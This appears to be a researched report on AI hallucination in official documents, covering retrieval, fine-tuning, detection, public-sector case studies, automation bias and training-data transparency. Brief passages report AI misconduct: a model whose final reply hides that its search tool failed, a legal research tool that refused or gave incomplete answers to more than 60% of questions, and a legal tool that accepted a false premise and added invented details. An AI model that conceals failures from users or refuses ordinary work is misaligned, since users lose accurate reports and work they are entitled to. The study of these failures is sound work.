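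The FACTS suite, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, separately tests how well models answer from memory, with web search, from a supplied document, and about images. Gemini 3 Pro led with an average of 69%. It scored 76% from memory and 84% with search, so search removed about a third of its errors, if the two sets of questions are comparable. With a supplied document it scored only 69%. That part is stricter because the replies are long, and a reply fails if the document doesn't support every claim. A reply also fails if it avoids the question, so a model cannot pass by saying very little. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on this part, at 74%, but lower from memory. The model that knows the most may therefore not be the best choice for an agency that mainly wants to summarise its files.

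Companies also test their models on real conversations. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reran ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error, and checked whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the reported one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use, because it selected conversations that had already gone wrong. Users can also report only the errors they notice, so the sample underrepresents errors they are less likely to catch, such as a wrong clause in an unfamiliar regulation.

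The same weakness affects a more reassuring figure from ChatSee.ai, a company that analysed more than 10,000 failures of AI systems in businesses and attributed fewer than 10% to hallucination and 31% to breakdowns in carrying out tasks or passing problems to a person. *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese commentary on whether hallucination has really been solved, takes this as a sign that the debate is moving on to reliability in general. But an invented detail may sit in a file for years without anyone recording a failure, while a broken workflow is usually obvious.

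Staff also need a model to give the right answer every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, in which Google DeepMind measures how often models get easy questions right on every attempt. The best model, from a rival company, scored 92.4%. A very small error rate can produce such a score. If a model answers a simple question correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance that it does so 100 times in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. An agency that asks this model the same question for every claim it processes would have about a 10% chance of at least one inexplicable mistake in every 100 claims.

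### Long answers

A report is more likely to contain an error than the answer to a short question, because it makes many claims. Suppose a report contains 40 factual claims and the model has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With 200 claims, it is about 87%. To keep the chance below 5% for the 40-claim report, the model could get no more than about one claim in 780 wrong.

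OpenAI's tests show the same effect in shorter replies. The news site Aigazine, citing the company's system card, reported that 0.8% of claims made by GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. If the errors were independent and both measures counted the same kind of error, these rates would imply about seven claims per response.

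Errors in a real report are often not independent. A model that confuses two officers with the same surname may get the rank, unit, dates and decorations all wrong. If errors always came in groups of four, a 1% error rate would still mean an average of 0.4 errors per 40-claim report, but only one report in ten would contain any. More reports would be entirely correct than if errors were independent, but those with errors would contain more of them.

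Asking for shorter reports therefore reduces the risk, but tests can give longer answers higher scores. OpenAI notes that a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria on HealthBench, its test of medical advice. The company now deducts points for length, about 1.5 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000 on the version for clinicians.

### Retrieval and where it fails

US officials hoped in 2024 that retrieval from trusted documents would stop models from making things up. In a typical retrieval system, software splits the documents into passages of a few hundred words and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When someone asks a question, the software converts the question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes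 an answer and usually cites the passages.

Every step can go wrong, and the failures add up. In a hypothetical system where the software finds the right passage 90% of the time, the model reads it correctly 95% of the time and the citation is right 95% of the time, all three steps succeed in only 81% of cases. Researchers have measured the overall result in law, where lawyers can check the answers against published cases.

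Magesh, Surani and colleagues, in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), put 202 legal questions to commercial research tools that retrieve from large legal databases. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw's tool on 33%, and GPT-4 without retrieval on 43%. Retrieval therefore helped a good deal, though the comparison is rough because the tools may have used different underlying models. Practical Law's rate was low, but more than 60% of its answers were refusals or incomplete.

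In that study, Lexis+ AI stated a legal standard for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had already overruled. A search by similarity of meaning can easily produce this sort of error, because a ruling and its replacement discuss the same subject in much the same words. Two editions of a travel regulation would cause the same problem, which an agency can reduce by removing superseded editions from the collection or labelling them with dates.

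Westlaw's tool had access to authoritative text and still invented a provision of the federal bankruptcy rules, much like the imaginary Regulation 14-307(b). Justice Ginsburg was in the majority in a case on same-sex marriage, but when the researchers asked why she had dissented, Practical Law's tool accepted the false premise and added more false details.

The search step also depends on what the model learned in training, because in many newer systems the model generates its own search terms. Jackson and colleagues show that a model that does not recognise an acronym searches for the wrong thing and gives a worse answer. This matters in defence, where the same acronym can refer to a weapon in one service and a form in another.

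Sometimes the search returns nothing, and the model may not tell the user. OpenAI tests for this by giving a model a task that needs search while the search tool is broken, then counting how often the final reply fails to mention the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A user who wrongly believes that an answer came from the agency's files, rather than the model's memory, is worse off than one who knows there was no search.

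Citations are a separate source of error. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers that four popular assistants gave to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. The first figure is higher partly because an accurate answer can still cite the wrong article. The test used free consumer versions, which are often weaker than the ones agencies buy.

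Newer models with live search still make many errors on hard questions. In February 2026, HalluHard tested leading models in multi-turn conversations about legal cases, medical guidelines, scientific research and computer code. It required a citation for each factual claim and checked whether the content of the cited source supported it. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30% of the time, a figure 張 also reports. HalluHard chose its questions to provoke errors, and Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.5, so current rates are probably lower.

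張 estimates that retrieval reduces hallucination by 30% to 70%. The reductions in the legal study are roughly in line with this, at 60% for Lexis+ AI and 23% for Westlaw's tool compared with GPT-4. A buyer can reasonably expect retrieval to remove a large part, but not all, of the errors on questions that the documents answer.

Governments have published fewer measurements of their own. In 2024 Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, had staff and a model summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know that AI had written some of the summaries gave the human ones 81% of the available marks and the model's 47%. A model can therefore summarise poorly even when it has the whole document. The gap does not show how a current model would do, because the trial used Llama 2, which was already dated, and the marks covered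 relevance and clarity as well as accuracy.

Intelligence agencies have a harder requirement to meet. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires US analysts to make clear which sources support their judgements. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* lists research questions from two Air Force units, including how to verify that a model meets this standard and how to connect Air Force datasets to a model without cutting off part of the data. Existing retrieval systems had presumably not settled these questions.

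The same page describes two officers' papers. Captain Jonathan Nicholson recommended retrieval because staff can update the documents immediately, and he cited the Air Force's NIPRGPT as a successful example. He wanted wide deployment to wait until researchers had dealt with cost and security. Andrew Keith compared ChatGPT and DeepSeek with a team of researchers who had classified the political objectives of past wars. ChatGPT agreed with the team in 60% of cases and DeepSeek in 53%. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, because historians disagree about why governments fight, and two human teams might also differ. Retrieval alone would not have closed the gap, since the difficulty was judging the material rather than finding it.

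The legal software company Harvey has built a test that comes closer to office work, with 120 tasks from 24 areas of law. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, graders check every document a model produces against the source files. Work that contains one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets all the other requirements.

### Training a model on an agency's own documents

An agency that wants a model trained on its own data, as Maynard Holliday did in 2023, would probably fine-tune an existing model rather than build one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of text. It works well for teaching a format, such as the layout of a memo, but is much less reliable for teaching facts.

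Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first questioned Google's PaLM 2 to find out which facts it could already recall, then fine-tuned copies of it on question-and-answer sets with different proportions of unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it also got worse at other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned.

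The proposed explanation is that each unfamiliar example teaches the model both a new fact and a tendency to state things its existing knowledge does not support. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts. An agency that fine-tunes a model on thousands of contract numbers might therefore get one that reproduces some of them correctly but is more likely to invent others.

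The experiment used one model, now old, and short question-and-answer pairs. An agency would probably train on whole documents instead. Yang, Band and colleagues tried that in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), using 265 books and articles totalling about 1.3 million tokens. Further training on the documents themselves did not help a small Llama 3 model answer questions about them. The researchers then had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens of new text about how the people, places and ideas in the documents were connected. After the model was trained on this text, its score on multiple-choice questions rose from 39% to 56%, where guessing would give 25%.

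So a model can learn a small collection of documents if its training text repeats each fact many times in different words, which fits what Kandpal and colleagues found about rare facts in web text. But the method needed about 350 times as much text as the original documents, all written by another model that might introduce errors. Retrieving the relevant passages for a model without this training worked slightly better, and combining the two worked best.

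Retrieval also lets an agency update a changed rule in minutes by replacing one document, while a fine-tuned model may keep repeating the old rule until someone retrains it. Retrieval software can check each user's permissions before it opens a file, but any user of a model fine-tuned on sensitive files may be able to extract their contents. For facts, retrieval is the better choice in most offices, and fine-tuning is worth considering mainly for style or for specialised vocabulary that a general-purpose model handles badly.

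### Detecting likely confabulations

Even if neither method removes all the errors, software may be able to flag the answers most likely to be wrong. The best-known technique is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. It relies on the fact that a model making up an answer tends to give a different one each time.

The software asks the model the same question about ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A second model groups the answers by meaning, putting "Paris" and "It's Paris" together. If a share *p*ₖ of the answers falls into group *k*, the semantic entropy is

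−Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Suppose someone asks when a depot opened and, of ten answers, five give 1962, three give 1964 and two give 1971. The entropy is about 1.03. It would be zero if all ten gave 1962. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would have an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of question sets and small or medium-sized open models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral. On average, semantic entropy was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for a simpler measure based only on word probabilities, without regard to meaning, and chance would give 50%.

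Measuring the entropy this way costs roughly ten times as much as producing a single answer, plus the comparisons. That would be a serious expense for a chatbot with two million users a week, though it might be acceptable for a few important answers. Some of the same researchers have trained small programs called probes to estimate the entropy from a model's internal activity during a single answer. Probes cost little to run but are somewhat less accurate, and they need access to the model's internals, which commercial vendors do not normally give. 張 mentions a newer variant that detects 73% of hallucinations within the first five tokens of an answer and costs 70% less.

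Semantic entropy can detect only confabulations. A model that learned a myth or an outdated rule from its training corpus will give the same wrong answer every time, and the software will report no uncertainty. The same happens when retrieval keeps supplying an outdated document.

Other tools compare each sentence of a summary with the source, which can catch consistent errors as long as the source itself is right. One that 張 describes has a precision of 0.85 on summaries of news articles, so 85% of the sentences it flags are faulty. Its combined score of 0.80 implies that it finds about three quarters of the faulty sentences.

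For example, suppose that 100 of an office's 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a detector catches 73 of them but also wrongly flags a tenth of the 900 correct answers. Staff would then have to check 163 answers instead of all 1,000 to find the 73 errors. The other 27 wrong answers would not be flagged, and readers who trust the detector may check those less carefully than they would without it.

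## Why do false AI statements get past human checking into official documents?

Detection software misses some errors, so most offices rely on a person to read a draft before it goes out. Since 2025, false statements have still appeared in a consultant's report on welfare penalties, a national AI policy, two US health documents and a police force's case for excluding football fans. Some organisations admitted using AI, while in other cases outsiders inferred it from the kind of error.

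### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review independently whether the computer system behind its rules for penalising jobseekers worked as intended. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, spotted errors in it and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025).

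Letters in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* show that Deloitte cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, on six different pages, and that she confirmed neither exists. Deloitte also quoted a judge on who must prove that a welfare debt is owed. A journalist told DEWR that the quotation does not appear in the court's orders and that Deloitte misspelled the judge's name. An invented statement of law is a serious fault in a report about whether a penalty system works properly.

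Deloitte disclosed its use of AI to the finance department before telling its client, DEWR. In a letter to the finance department on 2 September, it wrote that staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code. It complained that Deloitte had apologised for "poorly transcribed" references without mentioning AI as the cause, and it asked for the final instalment of A$97,587 back. The firm's chief executive conceded in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

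Deloitte corrected the references and maintained that its findings were unaffected. That may be true, since the technical analysis did not depend on law books. But if a firm can remove a source without changing the claims that cite it, the source gave those claims little support, and readers who took it as evidence were misled.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy at sittings on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and the government published it on 10 April for two months of public comment, according to African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (2026). On 25 April the news site News24 reported that the draft cited research that did not exist. The minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it the next day. At least 10% of the draft's academic references were fictitious, according to DLA Piper's *Withdrawal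 of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026), which also notes that the draft called for "vigilant human oversight" of AI.

Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reported that Malatsi called unverified AI citations the "most plausible explanation" for the fake sources. He could question the drafters, so his inference is better than an outsider's, but it is not an admission by whoever inserted the references. His statement, quoted in Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026), promised consequences for those responsible for "drafting and quality assurance", so the department did have people whose job was to check the document. Cabinet approval added little further checking, because ministers debate what a policy should do and are not expected to look up its footnotes. Each approval can still make the next reader more confident that someone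 else has checked the sources.

### Two American health documents

In May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which he presented as a scientific basis for policy. The online news outlet NOTUS found that at least seven of the cited papers did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as first author of one on adolescent anxiety, said she had researched the topic but had not written that paper. PolitiFact instead classed four of the same seven papers as invented and said the report misdescribed the findings of the other three.

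The White House blamed "formatting issues" and referred questions about AI to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which did not reply to PolitiFact. Nobody admitted using AI, but some of the web addresses in the references included a marker that OpenAI's software adds to citations, according to a Washington Post report reproduced in Marler's *MAHA and AI*. The marker is good evidence that someone collected references with a chatbot, but it does not show that a chatbot wrote the text.

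NOTUS reported that the White House replaced all seven references within hours, five with completely different ones. That speed suggests that the drafters started with the claims and added sources afterwards.

In June 2026, HHS published new funding rules for its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program that required grant recipients to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Two counties and two sexual health organisations sued. One of their lawyers looked up the seven articles cited in the funding notices. According to the plaintiffs' brief, published by Public Citizen (2026), two did not exist and three were not in the journals named. Those three had titles similar to those of real articles by the same authors, but the real articles did not support the department's claims. HHS had cited one of the three on how adolescents make sexual decisions, but the real article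 was about infection rates among adults with several partners.

The brief cited this pattern as evidence of AI use. The government did not defend the references in its response, according to Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026). On 19 August, Judge Cooper stopped HHS from implementing the policy while the case continues (*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). He called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" in his opinion (quoted in HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now*, 2026). He inferred this from the errors at an early stage of the lawsuit, and did not establish who had used AI or how. The plaintiffs also had many other objections to the policy, so they might have won without this one.

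Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) argues that the false references appeared where the law required evidence. Congress had reserved three quarters of the money for programmes already "proven effective", and the department acknowledged in its notice a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy. This does not prove that anyone at HHS knew the references were false. If an official asked a chatbot for studies on a subject that few people had studied, the model would have had little relevant training data and, for the reasons Kalai and colleagues give, some tendency to guess. Invented references are therefore more likely when an office needs studies on a subject with little research.

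### West Midlands Police and an imaginary match

On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group run by Birmingham City Council decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. After public criticism, the group asked the force to set out its evidence in writing. The force's report, for a meeting on 24 October, described a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023, but the two clubs had never played each other.

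The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs on 1 December that the error came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Within a week he wrote to correct this, saying someone had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. An officer or staff member had already told the police inspectorate that the match was "an AI hallucination", according to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). Microsoft said it could not reproduce the error, according to Gizmodo's *British police used Microsoft Copilot for faulty report that led to ban*, though these systems often give a different answer when asked the same question again.

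The fictitious match appeared in writing eight days after the ban, so it could not have caused the ban. However, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that some of the force's claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam also came from Copilot, and that a senior officer had included some AI-sourced material in a letter on 10 October, before the decision. The force's view of events in Amsterdam changed its plan from managing the away fans to excluding them. AI may therefore have contributed to the ban, but nobody has separated its influence from that of the officers' other mistakes.

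The report stated that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the true figure was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The report also claimed that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police knew of only one such incident, in which a Maccabi supporter was thrown into a canal. Cooke attributed the report's slant against the fans to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing beliefs. A force that already thought the fans were dangerous would have been unlikely to question a false statement from Copilot that supported that view.

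Two checks should have caught the errors. The force has a dedicated intelligence structure, but some of the material in the report never went through it, and the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The advisory group could also have questioned the evidence. The Committee found that the group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for a justification later. The group's members probably did not want to second-guess the police about policing, even though official accounts of the Amsterdam disorder were public.

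*Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) reports that Guildford lost his job over the affair and that the police complaints watchdog opened an investigation. The Committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence, and understood that its use had been unauthorised, but still criticised him for not finding out. Better records of where each statement came from would have let him find out quickly.

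### How common are such failures?

These cases cannot show how often AI puts false statements into official documents, because nobody counts the documents that were correct. A department may publish hundreds of AI-assisted reports a year without trouble. Nobody announces the errors, such as fake references, that editors and colleagues catch before publication, so the many errors found by journalists, academics and opposing lawyers are weaker evidence of poor internal checking than they seem.

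Publicised cases probably also include too many invented references and too few ordinary mistakes. Anyone with a library catalogue can show that a book does not exist, but a wrong figure attributed to a real report is much harder to find. Without a comparable count of errors from before chatbots, we can't tell whether official documents have become less accurate overall.

### Why reviewers miss the errors

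Editors have long used bad writing as a warning sign of mistakes. A drafter who misunderstands a subject tends to write vaguely about it, and reviewers slow down when a paragraph is muddled. A language model writes as smoothly about a regulation that does not exist as about one that does, so reviewers don't get this warning.

Invented references look right for much the same reason. Burton Crawford did write a book about the rule of law, but not the ones Deloitte cited. Keyes does study adolescent mental health. A model tends to combine names and topics that appear together in its training text. A reviewer who knows the field may find the reference more convincing than a novice would, because the name is familiar. A footnote also suggests that somebody has already looked up the source.

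Reviewers may not know to look for fabricated material. Deloitte's client had not agreed to AI-written citations, and the chief constable did not know that Copilot had been used. People who check human work expect errors such as a wrong page number or a misspelled name, and few would think to check whether a cited book exists.

Checking citations also takes time. Suppose it takes a minute to confirm that a source exists and ten minutes to find out whether it supports the sentence. For the 522 footnotes in the "Make America Healthy Again" report, the first check would take about nine hours and the second 87 hours, or more than two working weeks. As with the Pentagon's AI-drafted reports to Congress, the second check would use up much of the time saved on drafting, so there will be pressure to skip it.

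Checking a sample takes less work, but it works only when errors are common. If a tenth of the references are fictitious, as in South Africa, a random sample of 20 will include at least one fictitious reference about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only seven of 522 references are bad (1.3%), a sample of the same size will include at least one of them about 24% of the time.

### Experiments on automation bias

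Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when better evidence is available. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges.

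Language models support their recommendations with fluent arguments. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, because the spreadsheet was misleading unless one also read the interviews carefully. About 84% of consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those using GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had also received some training in using it. Graders still rated the AI-assisted recommendations as better written and argued, even when they were wrong. Deloitte's situation was similar. The lower score among the trained consultants suggests that brief training may increase confidence more than care.

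The most relevant experiment for government offices is reported in *LLMs in social services*. Gosciak and colleagues asked benefits caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles difficult questions about food assistance. Those without help answered 49% correctly. Others saw suggestions from a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers varied. Suggestions that were almost always right raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, to about three quarters, so the caseworkers must still have rejected many good suggestions. But on easy questions, which most people could answer alone, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds. The caseworkers seem to have had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, and telling staff to be more sceptical would not fix that.

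In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025), 127 law students completed realistic legal assignments. Those using a general reasoning model submitted more hallucinations than those working without AI, while those using a legal tool with retrieval submitted about as many as those without AI. Students are less experienced than practising lawyers, but junior staff often write first drafts.

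Evidence from defence is more indirect. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least knowledge of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge deferred to it most, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, so the pattern may not apply to officers reading a briefing. If it does, a department that has just given chatbots to three million people will have many staff in the group most likely to defer to AI.

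*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Its three experiments in the Netherlands involved 2,854 people, 1,345 of them civil servants. The advice was a simple score, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people respond to persuasive prose. Still, the finding suggests that part of the problem is deference to advice in general, which would also explain why Birmingham's advisory group accepted what the police told it.

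### Is a human in the loop a real safeguard?

Rules for government AI often require a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the output before it takes effect. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that most ask people to do something the evidence shows they do badly. He thinks the requirement can also do harm, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets the vendor and the agency shift responsibility to the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

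One answer is to hold reviewers more strictly responsible. Lawyers already are, since they sign what they file and can lose their licences. In November 2026, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), the US Justice Department's ethics office found that a department lawyer had filed an AI-drafted document containing invented quotations and then "knowingly and intentionally" misled the court about it. The threat of punishment did not make this lawyer check the draft, and it may have encouraged the cover-up. One case can't show how many other lawyers the threat did make more careful.

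Defenders of human review reply that people made mistakes long before chatbots. Jergas and Baethge (2015) combined studies of medical journals and found that about a quarter of references did not fully support the statement citing them, and about 12% were seriously wrong. Those articles had human authors and expert reviewers. Most of the errors that Cooke lists in the West Midlands report are also ones people make when working from someone else's notes. An agency therefore has to compare human-checked AI output with what its staff produced before, and a good model with mediocre checking might sometimes do better. But few people invent entire books, and a single tool used across a department can repeat the same kind of error in thousands of documents.

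Offices can design better checks. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. The AI's explanations reduced blind reliance on it when they made checking its answer much easier than solving the maze, but otherwise did little. A footnote that links to the relevant paragraph of a manual makes checking easier in the same way. Software can also look up every reference in a catalogue, which would have exposed most of the inventions described here before publication. It would not have caught HHS's misuse of real studies, so a person would still have to read the studies cited.

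The order of work also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think first, such as by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. A police analyst could likewise list the claims in the Dutch reports before reading Copilot's version. But participants liked the most effective designs least, so an agency that chooses software by staff satisfaction may well remove them.

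Green would keep human review, but he proposes that before an agency relies on its reviewers, it should have to show evidence that they can catch the errors. An office could test this with little effort by planting a few false references in drafts and counting how many the reviewers mark.

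## What can a buyer find out about a model's training data?

When a model answers from its training rather than from a source it cites, people outside the company that built it can look up the text it learned from only if the company has published it. Most companies publish a few paragraphs about their training data, and laws in the European Union and California now require them to add some detail. A few developers release the entire corpus.

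### Datasheets and system cards

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that dataset makers should answer a standard list of questions, such as why they made the dataset, how they collected and cleaned the data, and which uses it is unsuitable for. Google researchers later designed data cards, which present similar information more briefly for readers who are not engineers. Both work well for a single dataset with a known maker, but a frontier model's corpus mixes many datasets with billions of web pages, and no one could fill in a form for each.

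Developers of frontier models instead publish a system card, a long report on a new model's abilities and risks. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, but only one paragraph covers the training data. That paragraph describes "a proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, names Anthropic's crawler, and mentions deduplication. Elsewhere the card gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026. A buyer cannot learn from the card how much of the text came from government websites or how much is in Arabic. This seems to have changed little in the next release, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that part of the new card under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary".

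A Stanford-led team scores AI developers' openness out of 100 each year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Of the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two. The average fell partly because the researchers made the test harder, adding indicators that include some about how companies acquire data, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But data was a weak area in all three editions, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

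### Wrong labels on public datasets

Developers who want to document their training data may not know where it came from. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues reported in 2023 that popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of the datasets, and that more than half of the licence labels were wrong. A developer who copied those labels into a datasheet would unknowingly publish false information.

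The group later examined nearly 4,000 datasets of text, speech and video. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, but more than 80% of the content in the widely used datasets came from sources that barred commercial use. Dataset creators had collected restricted material and attached more permissive licences to the collections.

Permission can also change after a crawler has visited. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) checked 14,000 web domains and found that in a single year, site owners had completely closed off about 5% of the tokens in C4 to AI crawlers. Among the sources in C4 that owners updated most actively, the share was 28%. A useful record therefore needs the date of collection as well as the terms.

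### The European Union's template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and older ones have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the required form, which covers public datasets, licensed and other private data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. Developers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. They must also list the 10% of crawled domains from which they collected the most data, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

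For a crawl as broad as C4, which has 15.7 million domains, the list would contain about 1.6 million names. An agency could use software to check quickly whether the list included its own sites or those of the Pravda network.

The form has no question about accuracy. Its purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, is to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. The form also uses broad ranges for the amount of training data. Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed precise figures, criticises this choice in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in it may have learned from 10,000 times as much text as another.

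OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how a leading company fills in the form. OpenAI ticks the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one public dataset, Common Crawl. In the space for domain names, it lists kinds of site, including patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". It answers the question about whether it licensed data from rightsholders with "Other" rather than yes or no, and adds that it has broad partnerships that may include access to archives. It gives the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but does not explain who collected the pages from before OpenAI was founded in December 2015.

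OpenAI states on the form that it generated synthetic training data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, among other models, but it does not give the amount. A buyer can infer that errors in those models' output may have entered the new model's training data. OpenAI also states that its disclosures cover all later releases of the model, so a buyer of GPT-6.2 Astra may find only a form from September, whose last collection date of 6 August may no longer be correct.

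In its form for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also describes kinds of site instead of naming domains. It says the crawled sites include "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net", a description that covers most of the web.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades these forms. According to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, it had found 80 forms and graded 64 by early December 2026. Some of its grades are below.

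| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| PLLuM 12B | Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs | B+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

These grades rate the documentation, not the data, so a developer could get an A for fully describing a very poor corpus. Still, a government ministry and a publicly funded Swiss project both disclosed more than companies with far larger staffs.

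AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers who used Common Crawl do not state which snapshots they used. Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web every month or so, so without this information nobody can tell which pages they used. In August, no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. The forms are also hard to find, and the researchers came across several by accident.

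AIAL also lists 46 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, that it believes need a form but could not find one for. Four are IBM models, although IBM came top of the Stanford index. The list is preliminary, and AIAL may have missed some forms because they are so hard to find.

### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. They included developers that had not published the form or had ignored informal questions (Euractiv, *L'UE demande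 aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

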